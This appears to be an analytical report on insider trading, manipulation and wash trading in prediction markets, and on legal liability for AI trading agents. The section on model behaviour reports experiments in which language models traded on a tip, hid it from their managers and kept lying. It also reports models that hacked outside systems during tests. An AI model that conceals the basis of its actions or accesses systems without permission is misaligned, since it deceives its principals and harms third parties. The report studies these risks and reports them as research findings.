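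| Group | Wallets | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Orcas | 556 | Bet on one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their long shots |
| Bots | 760 | Appeared to be at least partly automated |
| Whales | 3,278 | Bet often and heavily across many markets |
| Small Fish | 7,761 | The remaining wallets |

*Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, describes the Orcas as the most likely insiders. It reports that 152 Orcas were active in military markets and won more than $8 million. Gillison, covering the study for Reuters, reported that these traders won 97.2% of their bets on average.

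The group chose Orcas for winning, so it is no surprise that they had a high win rate and an average return of 132%, compared with small average losses for Whales and Bots. Two other findings are better evidence because they do not depend on that choice. More than half of the Orcas placed their first long-shot bet within two days of opening an account. The group's earlier work also found that more than half of all long-shot bets on military markets won. If the prices of 35 cents or less had been accurate, at most 35% of those bets would have won, so somebody in those markets knew more than the prices reflected.

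Averages can also hide insiders. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, found a few wallets with perfect records in markets that depend on one person's decision, among a much larger number of losing bets. Some of these wallets could belong to insiders, but a large enough crowd of gamblers will also produce a few perfect records by chance.

Van Dyke is not among the 152 military Orcas, because he allegedly built up his position too slowly. Gomez-Cram and colleagues' method does seem to have flagged him. It flagged three accounts that bet on Maduro's removal, and one of them made exactly the profit stated in the indictment. A trader who knows a screen's rules could avoid being flagged by spreading purchases over several hours or by placing a few small bets from the same account afterward.

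Insiders do not seem to make most of the money on Polymarket. The collective found that Whales and Bots take most of the profits. An abstract posted by vcf (2026) describes a separate study of 588 million Polymarket trades, in which the top 1% of users captured 76.5% of profits. According to the abstract, insider trading is unlikely to explain the results of the largest winners, and successful traders tended to make money by leaving standing offers for others to accept.

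### Why most flagged traders could be innocent

Suppose 10,000 wallets each place one large bet on a military event at 20 cents. One hundred belong to insiders, who always win. The other 9,900 belong to traders with no information beyond what the price reflects, so 20% of them win by luck. An investigator first looks at all the winners, then only at those whose accounts were less than two days old. Assume that 60% of insiders and 10% of other traders use accounts that new.

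| Wallets remaining | Insiders | Others | Share who are insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Winners | 100 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Winners with new accounts | 60 | 198 | 23% |

Insiders are 23 times as common among the wallets left after the two tests as among all the wallets, but more than three-quarters of the people in the remaining group are innocent. If insiders had owned 1,000 of the 10,000 wallets, the same tests would leave 600 insiders and 180 others, so 77% of the suspects would be guilty. The investigator can't tell from the trades which situation applies, because nobody knows how many insiders there are.

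Requiring repeated wins would rule out most of the lucky traders. Only about 79 of the 9,900, or 0.8%, would win three unrelated bets in a row at 20 cents. But the test would also miss any insider who knew only one secret. Van Dyke's alleged bets would not count as 13 separate wins, because they all depended on closely related events.

*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, whose author has developed a rival method, lists several kinds of innocent trader who would match the pattern of Gomez-Cram and colleagues' 1,950 accounts. A newcomer may join during a war, make one lucky bet and leave. Some regular traders open a new account for each event to protect their privacy, and others create accounts to collect promotional rewards. A programmer may run a bot for a single event, then switch it off. No one has checked the 1,950 accounts against a list of confirmed insiders, so the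 share of false positives is unknown.

### What a bet can reveal to a foreign military

Anyone can see a suspicious purchase on Polymarket's offshore venue as soon as it happens. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that Orcas bet first around major military events, and that Whales and Bots then bought the same contracts. Hours before the June 2025 strikes on Iran, for example, an Orca bet that the United States would act. A Bot then bet $200,000 on the same outcome and a Whale bet $100,000, according to Gillison. The collective saw a similar pattern before the strikes of February 2026.

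This is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it. All the traders may have been reacting to the same reports of aircraft movements or evacuated embassies, with the smaller traders acting sooner. The researchers also identified the Orcas after the results were known, while a trader at the time would have had to choose which of many long-shot bettors to follow. As the Anti-Corruption Data Collective notes, copying is legal, and the public record that makes it possible also let the researchers find the Orcas.

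Followers' trades make the signal easier to see, whatever their reasons for trading. Each contract names an event and a deadline, so a sudden rise in the price of "US strikes Iran by February 28?" indicates when an attack might happen as well as how likely it is. If the contract for an earlier date does not rise too, an observer can narrow the likely timing to the period between the two dates.

A foreign military can also act on weaker evidence than a trader needs. If a surprise attack would cost 20 times as much as keeping air defense crews on alert for a night, and the alert would prevent the loss, the alert is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack that night is above 5%. A trader buying at 17 cents needs a chance above 17% to expect a profit. Some precautions, such as moving a leader to another building, can be worthwhile at even lower odds because they take very little effort.

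Adversaries face the same false positives as researchers, though, and would often go on alert because of gamblers who were just lucky. A government could exploit this by betting on attacks it did not intend to make. A decoy bet as large as Van Dyke's alleged stake would cost about $33,000, which is trivial for a military.

No study described here documents a military acting on a bet. Van Dyke's alleged purchases were visible for up to a week before the raid, and US forces still captured Maduro. The raid's success doesn't show that the bets were harmless. Prosecutors say Van Dyke helped carry it out, and if the bets had warned the defenders, he and other soldiers could have been killed. David Szakonyi, who co-founded the collective, told Gillison that it would be "naive" to think foreign intelligence agencies are not watching these markets. That seems right, since watching costs them almost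 nothing.

### Whether trading data can show a breach of duty

Defenders of suspected traders can object that no pattern of bets shows a breach of duty, and they are right about an individual trade on a public ledger. A colonel's aide, a hobbyist who tracks military aircraft and a gambler could each buy the same contract in the same minute, and only the aide would have broken a duty. Mitts and Ofir's examples include a user called romanticpaul, who bought contracts on Taylor Swift's engagement in the days before she announced it. That trader could have been a friend who promised to keep the secret, somebody who overheard it, or a fan who guessed.

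Tracing the money rarely shows who made a trade. Funds often pass through a company that pools thousands of customers' money, so an outsider can trace them to the company but not to the person. Investigators with subpoena powers can trace them further.

Trading data becomes much stronger evidence once investigators know who made the trades. Prosecutors say that Spagnuolo traded shortly after looking at Google's internal information. If a company's access logs show that an employee opened a confidential file before each of several winning bets, luck and public research become poor explanations. The employee's signed agreements can then establish a duty to the company. The ledger alone therefore can't show how many trades were illegal, but investigators can still use it to decide whom to investigate.

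### How an AI forecaster could resemble an insider

A skilled AI agent that used only public information could show most of the same signs as an insider.

| Sign | Why an insider would show it | Why an AI forecaster might |
|---|---|---|
| New wallet | To hide | Its software creates a wallet for each strategy |
| Large bet on a long shot | Knows the outcome | Bets most where its estimate is furthest from the price |
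| Trades just before the event | Learns the date late | Public clues often appear just before the event |
| Only one type of market | Has access to one organization | Specializes in one source of data |
| Stops after the event | Has no more secrets | Its principal switches it off |

The best way to tell insiders from traders who analyze public information is by how often they lose. Suppose an agent analyzes public flight records and buys contracts at 20 cents that really have a 50% chance of paying out. Its average return is 150%, more than the Orcas' 132%, but it loses half its bets. An insider with reliable information should lose very few.

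That difference appears only over many bets. After four such bets, the agent has a 31% chance of having won at least three, which would meet the Orcas' 75% threshold. Its chance of meeting the threshold falls to 14% after eight bets and about 2% after twenty. An agent that places a few large bets could easily look like an insider, and one whose principal replaces its wallet after every event would never build a record long enough to dispel that suspicion.

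If the agent's software stores every page it read and every estimate it made, with the times, the principal can use these records to show how the agent reached its conclusion before the trade. They would be much better evidence than Geragos's general claim that the information was public. But a principal who already knew a secret could ask an agent to find public facts that pointed to the same answer, then present that research as the reason for the trade. Investigators would need to see the principal's instructions and any private files the agent had opened, as well as its web searches.

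## Who is responsible when an agent uses private information

An agent's records can show which files it opened before it traded. To prove fraud under Rule 180.1, the CFTC also has to show that a person deceived the source of the information, on purpose or recklessly. An employee who personally bets on an employer's secret owes the employer a duty, knows the secret and places the bet, but an employee's agent may find the secret and place the bet without the employee knowing at the time.

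No reported US decision applies Rule 180.1 to a trade that an AI agent chose by itself, so anyone predicting the outcome of such a case has to extrapolate from decisions about people.

### Five test cases

In each of these cases, a principal tells an agent to make as much money as it can on prediction markets, and learns only afterwards how it did so.

| What the agent does | Duty to the source | Deception | Who knew | Likely result |
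|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissions a poll | None | None | Does not matter | Lawful |
| Pays a campaign worker for an unreleased poll | The worker's, to the campaign | The worker's secret sale | The worker; the agent saw the messages | Worker liable if there was a duty; principal undecided |
| Trades on the principal's work email | The principal's, to the employer | Secret use of the employer's information | The agent saw the email; the principal may have read it | Principal liable if knowing or reckless; otherwise undecided |
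| Enters a company's server with a stolen password | None needed, under *Dorozhko* | Posing as an authorized user | No person | Undecided |
| Infers a merger from public data | None | None | Does not matter | Lawful |

The poll is lawful, as Théo's was, because the client owes nobody a duty not to trade on it. The agent could still create a problem by lying. For example, claiming to work for a university to get a lower price from the polling firm could be wire fraud against the firm, and a court might also treat the lie as deception connected with the trade.

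In the case of the tip, the campaign worker is the easiest person to charge, but only if the worker owed the campaign a duty. DLA Piper's *DOJ and CFTC bring insider trading charges involving event contracts* (2026) lists campaign volunteers among the people whose duties are unclear, because they may never have signed a confidentiality agreement. The firm suggests SEC Rule 10b5-2, which covers only securities, as a guide. Under that rule, a duty exists if the person agreed to keep the information confidential, the two sides have a history of sharing confidences, or the source is a close relative.

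Suppose the worker is a paid employee who did sign an agreement. The agent's payment is the personal benefit that *Dirks* requires. A human buyer would be liable too if they knew or should have known about the breach, and a "delete this after reading" message from the worker would help prove that they did. But here the agent received the message and the principal never saw it. What an employee learns on the job normally counts as the employer's knowledge. No court has decided whether the same is true of text that a person's software has processed.

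The email case is the most likely to happen by accident. An employee gives an agent access to a work inbox for office tasks, and the agent reads that a product launch has slipped past the date in an event contract and buys "No". Most companies require employees to keep such information confidential, as King & Spalding note, so the employee's duty is clear, but it is less clear that the employee used the information, since the agent chose the trade.

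The employee might argue that the agent was following instructions given before the email arrived. SEC Rule 10b5-1 provides a defense of this kind in securities law, protecting a trade made under a plan the trader adopted before learning the secret. But anyone who influences the trades later must not know the secret either, and an agent that reads the inbox and decides what to buy would defeat the purpose of that condition. The CFTC has no equivalent rule for event contracts, and no court has decided how the defense would apply to an agent.

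If the principal is the company itself, the trade probably does not violate Rule 180.1, because the company owns the launch date and deceives nobody by trading on it. Kalshi's own rules would still forbid the trade. If the inbox also holds a client's secrets, the company owes the client a duty and is in the same position as the employee.

Inference from public data is lawful because the agent does not breach anyone's confidence. But an agent may misjudge what is public, since a leaked document on an internet forum looks much like any other web page.

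### Hacking as deception

In October 2007, according to the SEC, a Ukrainian named Oleksandr Dorozhko hacked into a server that held the unpublished quarterly results of the US company IMS Health. Within about an hour, before the results were announced, he bought about $41,700 of put options, which gain value when a share price falls. He sold them the next morning for a profit of about $286,000. The trial judge refused to freeze the money because Dorozhko owed no duty to IMS Health or its shareholders.

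In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), the Second Circuit disagreed with that reasoning. It held that a lie can be deceptive even if the liar has no duty to anyone, although silence is deceptive only if there is a duty to speak. A hacker who poses as an authorized user tells such a lie. The court added that exploiting a weakness in a program might be theft rather than deception, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider how Dorozhko had got in.

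How an agent gets into a company's system would affect whether Rule 180.1 applies. If it logs in with an employee's password, *Dorozhko* supports a finding of deception. If it exploits a software flaw, the act may be theft without deception, and so outside the rule. If it guesses the address of a page that the company left public, it may not have broken in. The Supreme Court has not ruled on these questions.

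Theft can be enough for liability when the information belongs to the federal government. According to Debevoise, one charge against Van Dyke is that he "stole, converted, or misappropriated" information held by a federal agency and traded on it, knowing or recklessly disregarding that it was not public. Other laws punish unauthorized access to computers, whatever the intruder does with the data, but the main federal statute requires the access to be intentional, and a principal who asked an agent only to make a profit may not have intended any unauthorized access.

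A principal who knows about the break-in is in much more trouble. In *United States v. Khalupsky* (2021), the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of two men who had traded on press releases that hackers stole from newswires. The men had not done the hacking, but they knew where the releases came from.

### Why a profit goal makes scienter hard to place

Prosecutors usually prove intent from what people wrote, said and did. Van Dyke's alleged request to delete his account is one example of such evidence, because an innocent trader would have less reason to make it. Debevoise lists such signs of "consciousness of wrongdoing" among the things prosecutors will look for. A principal's intent is harder to infer from an agent's behavior, because the agent might, for example, open a new wallet without the principal knowing.

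Prosecutors can prove little from an instruction to make a profit, since nearly every investor wants profit and the instruction neither mentions nor excludes confidential files. They can learn more from what the principal let the agent access. A principal who connects a work inbox and a trading account has given the agent everything it needs to make an insider trade, whereas one who connects a public news feed has little reason to expect such a trade.

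| What the principal did | Likely finding about the principal |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to search confidential email for trades | Intent |
| Saw the agent trade on a confidential email, then left it running unchanged | Recklessness for later trades, but probably not for the first |
| Connected a work inbox and a trading account without restrictions | Uncertain |
| Connected only public sources, after which the agent broke into a server | Neither intent nor recklessness |

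The third row is the difficult one because recklessness requires an obvious danger, not just carelessness. A securities lawyer who made this connection would find it hard to claim ignorance, but a retail customer who followed an online tutorial might not have thought of the danger.

Singapore's Court of Appeal has dealt with a related problem. The crypto exchange Quoine suffered a technical failure in 2017, and a trading program belonging to the firm B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. A majority of the court ruled for B2C2 after considering what the programmer knew, since the program only did what he had written, and finding that he had not known of any such mistake.

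That approach works when a person has specified the program's responses in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that it depends on a close match between what the human intended and what the algorithm did, which courts can't assume for complex agents. The paper suggests that Lord Mance's dissent may last longer. He would have considered how a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen the transactions. The employee in the inbox example would probably fail that test, because any reasonable person who saw the email and the trade together would recognize the problem. But the test is for undoing a contract, and using it to convict someone of fraud would make people criminals for things they did not know.

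### What models do when a tip would help

The danger is more obvious the more often agents misuse information. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn (2023), reported the first well-known experiment. In a simulation, GPT-4 acted as the investment manager of a struggling firm. Public analysis recommended holding a falling stock, but a colleague told GPT-4 about a surprise merger and warned that management would be unhappy if it used inside information. GPT-4 sometimes bought the shares and then hid the real reason from its manager, although the prompt did not tell it to lie.

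The result does not settle whether the model intended to deceive. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. The program will trade on the tip and deny doing so a quarter of the time, without any aim. Shkolnikov also points out that the experimenters supplied the role and the pressure, and that changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model traded.

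This objection has limited bearing on the principal's liability, because someone who knows that a model often trades on tips has been warned, whatever causes the behavior. GPT-4 lied to its manager, who corresponds to the principal, whereas Rule 180.1 concerns deception of the source of the information. If a real agent hid the basis of a trade from its principal, the concealment would be evidence that the principal did not know it.

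Later tests show large differences between models. In *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior* (2025), the research group Aithos ran the scenario on seven models, using 36 variations that kept the dilemma the same, with 300 runs of each. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-OSS-120B refused to trade on the tip. Models from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba often did trade. For three of those four, the trading rate ranged from 0% to a high of between 70% and 88%, depending on superficial details. Even the name of the fictional firm affected whether Meta's Llama 3.3 traded.

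| Name of the firm in the prompt | Runs in which Llama 3.3 traded on the tip |
|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

A principal who tested such a model once, with one wording, could easily conclude wrongly that it was safe. The original scenario is also an unreliable test. In a follow-up, *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, Aithos ran 200 rewordings 100 times each. Llama 3.3 traded in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt but only 1% with much shorter versions. The published experiment may have been in the model's training data, leading the model to imitate it. Shorter prompts may also put less pressure on the model, even if they describe the same situation.

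Claude Sonnet 4 never traded on the tip in 20,000 runs of that follow-up, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.015% in this scenario. The refusals are relevant to Robinhood's customers because its built-in agents use models from OpenAI or Anthropic, although customers who connect their own agent can choose any model.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent replication, tested both single agents and teams. The researchers used seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families. In the teams, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third made the trade and reported to management. The researchers combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times per model. No prompt told the agents to use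 the tip or hide it.

| Outcome | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in its report, among runs that traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept lying when asked directly, among runs that hid it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Once they had traded, teams lied about as often as single agents. The main difference was that teams were almost twice as likely to trade. When the simulated firm's survival was at stake, teams traded on the tip in 95.6% of runs, compared with 41.5% for single agents. Even with ethical instructions, teams under the same threat traded, hid the tip and kept lying in 80% of runs, 71 percentage points more than single agents.

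These figures are poor estimates for the best current agents because the tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and another AI model classified the results. No replication on the leading models of 2026 appears to have been published. The closest test is *Business Arena* (2026), which fines agents in a simulated marketplace when they trade without required approvals. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalized violations, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 and MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7. Stronger models generally complied better, but the test did not involve inside information.

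Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy wrote *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024) after several failed attempts to reproduce the insider trade. They eventually got models to disregard basic financial ethics and regulation, but did not test whether the models would lie about it.

In all the insider trading tests described here, a colleague labels the tip as inside information, which also makes the violation easy to recognize. Emails in a real inbox have no such label. A model that always refuses the labeled tip might still trade on news of a delayed launch, particularly through an event contract, since many corporate policies were written with only shares in mind. No experiment described here has tested this.

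### Evidence from outside the simulations

No publicly documented case exists of an AI agent trading event contracts on misappropriated information without being told to. The known defendants are all people, who allegedly chose their own trades. In the live trial by Zhang and colleagues, the models traded with real money under explicit safety constraints, and they had research tools but no access to a principal's private files. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence of what an agent with access to an inbox would do.

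The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that agents don't trade on private information. An agent's purchase looks like anybody else's on the public ledger, and a principal who discovered that their agent had made such a trade would have good reasons to keep quiet. Even if only one agent in 10,000 traded on a confidential file each year, the 150,000 agent accounts at Robinhood would produce about 15 such trades a year.

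There is better evidence that agents will enter systems without permission. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked into outside organizations, according to Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans*. The models were being tested on offensive cyber skills at the time. A trading agent has no instruction to attack anything, so the incidents do not show how often one would break into a server to get an earnings report.

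The incidents do make it harder for developers to argue that nobody could have foreseen unauthorized access. The case for foreseeability is weaker against a retail customer, who may never have heard of them. Foreseeability mostly helps to prove negligence, since a person can fail to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable risk without being reckless. Deploying an agent with hacking tools and no limits on what it can access would be stronger evidence of recklessness than deploying one that can only read news.

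### Where responsibility could fall

Under the existing test for fraud, liability depends on the principal's own knowledge or recklessness, which protects people from punishment for acts they could not have expected. The objection is that this test rewards principals for never reading the agent's records, since they keep the profits and avoid learning something that could make the next trade reckless.

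Courts have a partial answer in the doctrine of willful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Turning off an agent's record-keeping after a suspicious win might qualify, but not reading the records probably would not. Courts can also make an innocent person hand over the proceeds of someone else's fraud. But if the agent is not a person and the principal did not know it was using private information, there may be no fraud, and so no proceeds of fraud to recover.

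Prosecutors might instead rely on the principal's promises to the trading venue. Jacobs, McKay and Salley expect fraud cases based on terms of service to become more common, because many traders in event contracts owe no traditional duty. A customer who accepts Kalshi's rules while planning to break them has lied to Kalshi, but one who meant to obey them and whose agent then broke them looks more like someone who breached a contract.

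**Employer-style liability.** Employers are generally responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, even if they did not know about it. The Commodity Exchange Act similarly attributes to a person or company the acts of any "official, agent, or other person" acting for them within the scope of that role. If this rule applied to AI agents, principals would be liable whether or not they knew what their agents did, so they would gain no advantage by not checking.

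The main objection is that an employer is vicariously liable for fraud only if an employee committed it. An AI agent is not a legal person, and no court has held that it can have the intent that fraud requires. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents under the common law. It also discusses a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law gets stronger as a system becomes more autonomous.

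A court could treat the software as if it were a human employee with the same information. That would settle the email case, but it would be harsh on a customer with $500 in an account and no way to inspect the model. Responsibility would be harder to assign in a team of agents. One agent might read the inbox and report only that a launch "will probably be late", and another might trade on the report without seeing the email. US courts already disagree about whether a company can commit fraud when no single employee knew all the relevant facts.

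CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires firms registered with the agency to diligently supervise how their employees and agents handle customer accounts. The CFTC can enforce this without proving that anyone intended fraud. A similar duty for principals could require them to keep confidential files separate from trading accounts, which costs little and would prevent the email case.

The existing duty to supervise covers registered firms, not ordinary customers. It is also hard to say what diligent supervision of an agent would involve. A person who approves each order might see "buy 500 'No' at 60 cents" without learning that the idea came from a confidential email. Checking the source of every trade would be more useful, but it would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

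**Developer liability.** Developers can change how a model behaves for all its users at once. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honesty, none about insider trading. The share of team runs that ended in sustained lying fell from 62% to 15%, while accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most about three percentage points. If developers can prevent so much misconduct with so little loss of accuracy, there is a good argument for holding them liable when they don't try.

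The objection to holding the developer responsible is that it usually lacks the facts that make a trade illegal. The developer can't tell from an email about a delayed launch whether the principal owns the company, works for it or read the news in a press release. The developer of an open-weight model may not even know that the principal exists. Developers also take no share of the trading profit. Helping someone break the Commodity Exchange Act is a violation only if the helper acts willfully, and selling a general-purpose model would rarely meet that test.

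Robinhood, a broker that connects AI models to customers' accounts, told Adoni for *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (2026) that customers are "solely responsible" for how their agents are built and what they do. Adoni doubts that regulators will put all the blame on the customer. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) compares this to the dispute over whether developers of crypto protocols are liable for what users do with them, which years of litigation have not resolved. It predicts a similar dispute over AI agents unless Congress provides a clearer framework.

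## Documented manipulation of prices, events and settlements

An insider who trades on a secret usually moves the price toward the truth, whereas a manipulator pushes the price away from the evidence, changes the event, or corrupts the settlement that decides which side wins. People have done or tried all three on prediction markets. There is no public evidence that an AI agent carried out any of the episodes below, though agents could make some of the steps easier.

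| Act | Cost | Gain | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a price | Paying more for contracts than they are worth | A sale to traders who follow, or a benefit outside the market | Other traders bet against the manipulator |
| Changing the event | Whatever the action costs | The contract's payout | Too few contracts are on offer, or the exchange spots the trade |
| Corrupting settlement | Access to the source, or enough votes | The contract's payout | Somebody corrects the source or outvotes the manipulator |

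Holding a price at a false level can cost a manipulator far more than pushing it there. Suppose "Yes" contracts trade at their true value of 40 cents, and the price rises by a cent for every 1,000 bought. Pushing it to 60 cents takes 20,000 contracts at an average of 50 cents, for an expected loss of $2,000. If other traders then offer 100,000 more at 60 cents, the manipulator must either let the price fall or buy those too, for an additional expected loss of $20,000.

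Somebody who can make the event happen has much better odds of profiting than somebody who can only push the price. In the same market, that person can keep buying until "Yes" costs nearly a dollar, and will make about $18,000 on 60,000 contracts. Somebody who only pushes the price needs either other traders who will follow the move and buy the contracts, or a reason to want the false price.

### The Romney trader on Intrade

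The best-documented case of a trader who may have wanted to distort the price comes from the 2012 US presidential election. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) studied every trade in the election-winner market on the exchange Intrade, which stopped trading in 2013. The records identified accounts only by number. One account, which they call Trader B, bet only on Mitt Romney or against Barack Obama, and lost almost $6.9 million. In *The Romney Whale*, Sethi (2013) put the loss on bets from the final two weeks alone at close to $4 million. Trader B placed about a third of all the money bet on Romney in that period.

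On the afternoon of Election Day, Intrade's order book contained bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30% of face value, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71%. These orders stayed open as news arrived, when most traders avoid leaving large orders standing because better-informed people will accept them. As results came in, Obama's price rose on Betfair, a larger exchange, but stayed near 70% on Intrade for hours. Trader B spent over $375,000 in the 90 minutes from 7:30 pm to keep it there. When he stopped at about 9 pm, as voting ended in Colorado, Obama's Intrade price quickly rose to the Betfair level.

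Other traders could see the gap but had trouble closing it. Buying up the offers would have taken more than $100,000, and nobody could send new money to Intrade at short notice. Obama contracts had also been 5 to 10 points cheaper on Intrade than on Betfair for months. Arbitraging that difference required deposits on both exchanges and exposure to the pound, since Betfair did not use dollars.

Most of the $6.9 million Trader B lost was an ordinary losing bet. He traded about 2.06 million contracts with a face value of $10 each. If Betfair's prices were right, he overpaid by 50 cents to $1 per contract, so his expected loss from distorting the price was $1 million to $2 million. By comparison, the presidential campaigns and their allies spent over $2.6 billion that year.

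His motive is uncertain. Someone who simply expected Romney to win could have bet on him more cheaply at Betfair, though Americans found that exchange hard to use. He might also have been hedging a bet that share prices would fall, since shares had risen with the Republican candidate's chances in 2004. But that link seems to have disappeared by 2012, when the S&P 500 slipped slightly during the first debate even though it went badly for Obama. Rothschild and Sethi think it more plausible that he wanted to make Romney look competitive, to keep up donations, morale and turnout. If so, he probably failed, because people were already discussing possible manipulation on Intrade and anyone could compare its prices with Betfair's.

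### How long a false price lasts

The Intrade data cannot show what the price would have been without Trader B. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided this problem by running an experiment on 817 markets on the site Manifold. In each market they chose at random whether to raise the price by five percentage points by buying "Yes", lower it by five by buying "No", or do nothing. They compared the average price in the "Yes" and "No" groups.

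| Time since the purchases | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half the distortion therefore remained after two months, although the purchases were not based on any information. This is probably because traders treat a price as evidence. A five-point rise looks as if somebody has learned something, so people who would otherwise have sold become less sure of themselves.

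Manifold is easy to manipulate, however. During the main experiment, traders used a play currency that they could turn into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where a five-point move would have cost them more than $2, and the average market had only 27 traders. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 37% of the distortion disappeared within a week, compared with 25% across all markets. Where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, 47% disappeared, compared with 23% for other questions, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096).

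A follow-up in 110 markets used a currency that users could redeem for dollars. The researchers moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The distortion shrank within days but did not vanish. The researchers suspect, though nobody has tested it, that a move of the same size might last longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to reverse and look more like the work of an insider.

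### Why manipulators might improve accuracy

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that a manipulator's presence can make prices more accurate. In the paper's model, the manipulator earns trading profits like anyone else but also wants the price to be near a target that other traders don't know. The manipulator's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the distance between the price and the target.

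The manipulator's purchases carry no information about the event, so informed traders expect to profit by betting against them. This makes research more profitable. In the earlier example, the trader had no reason to buy a $5,000 poll because they could expect to make only $4,200 from it. If trading against a manipulator adds $1,000 to that, the poll becomes worth buying, and the trader's bets move the price to reflect its findings.

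In this model, a manipulator's average target price has no effect on market prices because traders adjust for it. If they expect a manipulator to add ten points, they subtract ten. Greater uncertainty about the target can improve accuracy because it increases what informed traders stand to gain.

This result and the Manifold experiment answer different questions, though they seem to contradict each other. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson accepts that a manipulator's purchase raises the price if everyone else behaves the same. His claim is about average accuracy once traders know that manipulators may be present and have adjusted their research. Rasooly and Rozzi measured the effect of unexpected purchases in markets where no one could gain more than a tiny amount by investigating.

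The model's assumptions matter more than the apparent contradiction. It assumes that there is only one manipulator and that everyone knows how strongly the manipulator wants to reach its target price. It also assumes that traders are indifferent to risk, pay no transaction costs and never run out of money. On Intrade, traders ran out of money they could use in time, and the false price lasted for hours. In a thin market on an obscure event, there may also be nobody who can do the research for any amount of money.

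Manipulation has failed in some laboratory experiments and succeeded in others. Hanson and colleagues paid some participants more when the market price was higher, but the other traders knew which way these manipulators would push and corrected for it. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011), Deck, Lin and Porter told manipulators the true outcome, gave them plenty of cash, and paid them only when people watching the market made bad forecasts, so trading losses did not matter to them. These manipulators destroyed the market's ability to combine information and misled the forecasters.

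Deck and colleagues deliberately tilted the design in the manipulators' favor and ran only one session of each version. Their setup models a government or a rich campaign donor fairly well, but it is a poor model of a trader who wants to make money. They found that unfilled offers in the order book remained informative even when completed trades did not, so a reader who suspects manipulation has reason to check the order book as well as the last price.

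Automated manipulation does not require AI. Deck and colleagues describe an experiment by Veiga and Vorsatz in which a robot with no information bought early and sold late. The robot made money and could raise average prices when the asset was worth little, even though some human traders knew the asset's value. But it did not significantly affect the last price.

An AI agent could watch thousands of small markets for ones whose prices are cheap to move, and spread its purchases over many wallets so that they appear to come from independent traders. Spreading purchases is harder on Kalshi, where each account needs a customer with a verified identity. The agent also cannot make the contracts cheaper, so in the opening example it would still need $10,000 for the first 20,000 contracts and would expect to lose $2,000 of it. Agents also make it cheaper to correct distorted prices. Few people would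 investigate a distortion worth $2, but an agent might if the research cost a few cents.

### Trading with oneself

Some manipulators try to inflate a market's apparent activity rather than move its price. Wash trading means buying and selling without taking a real position, for example between two wallets owned by the same person. US law prohibits it. On Polymarket's offshore venue, it can push a market up the home page, which by default has ranked markets by 24-hour volume. It can also make a price appear to reflect the views of many traders.

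*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimated that nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume from November 2022 to October 2025 was probably wash trading. The share peaked at almost 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% by early October. Over the whole period, the estimated share was 45% in sports markets, 17% in elections, 12% in other politics and 3% in crypto.

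Their method first scores each wallet by how often it closes its positions instead of holding them until settlement. Because this score alone would also flag honest market makers, the method repeatedly adjusts each wallet's score toward the scores of the wallets it trades with. Market makers trade with many kinds of wallets, so their scores fall, while wash traders trade mostly with one another and keep high scores. The method then counts trades between high-scoring wallets as likely wash trades.

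*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) gives much lower figures, with a median wash trading share of 0.97% and a maximum of 22.2% across 600 Polymarket markets. But the study counted only wallets trading with themselves and pairs of wallets that quickly swapped sides, so it could miss a ring of three wallets, and it presents its figure as a lower bound. A median across markets also gives a small market as much weight as a huge one. The network estimate is probably closer to the true share of volume, although there is no list of confirmed wash trades to check it against.

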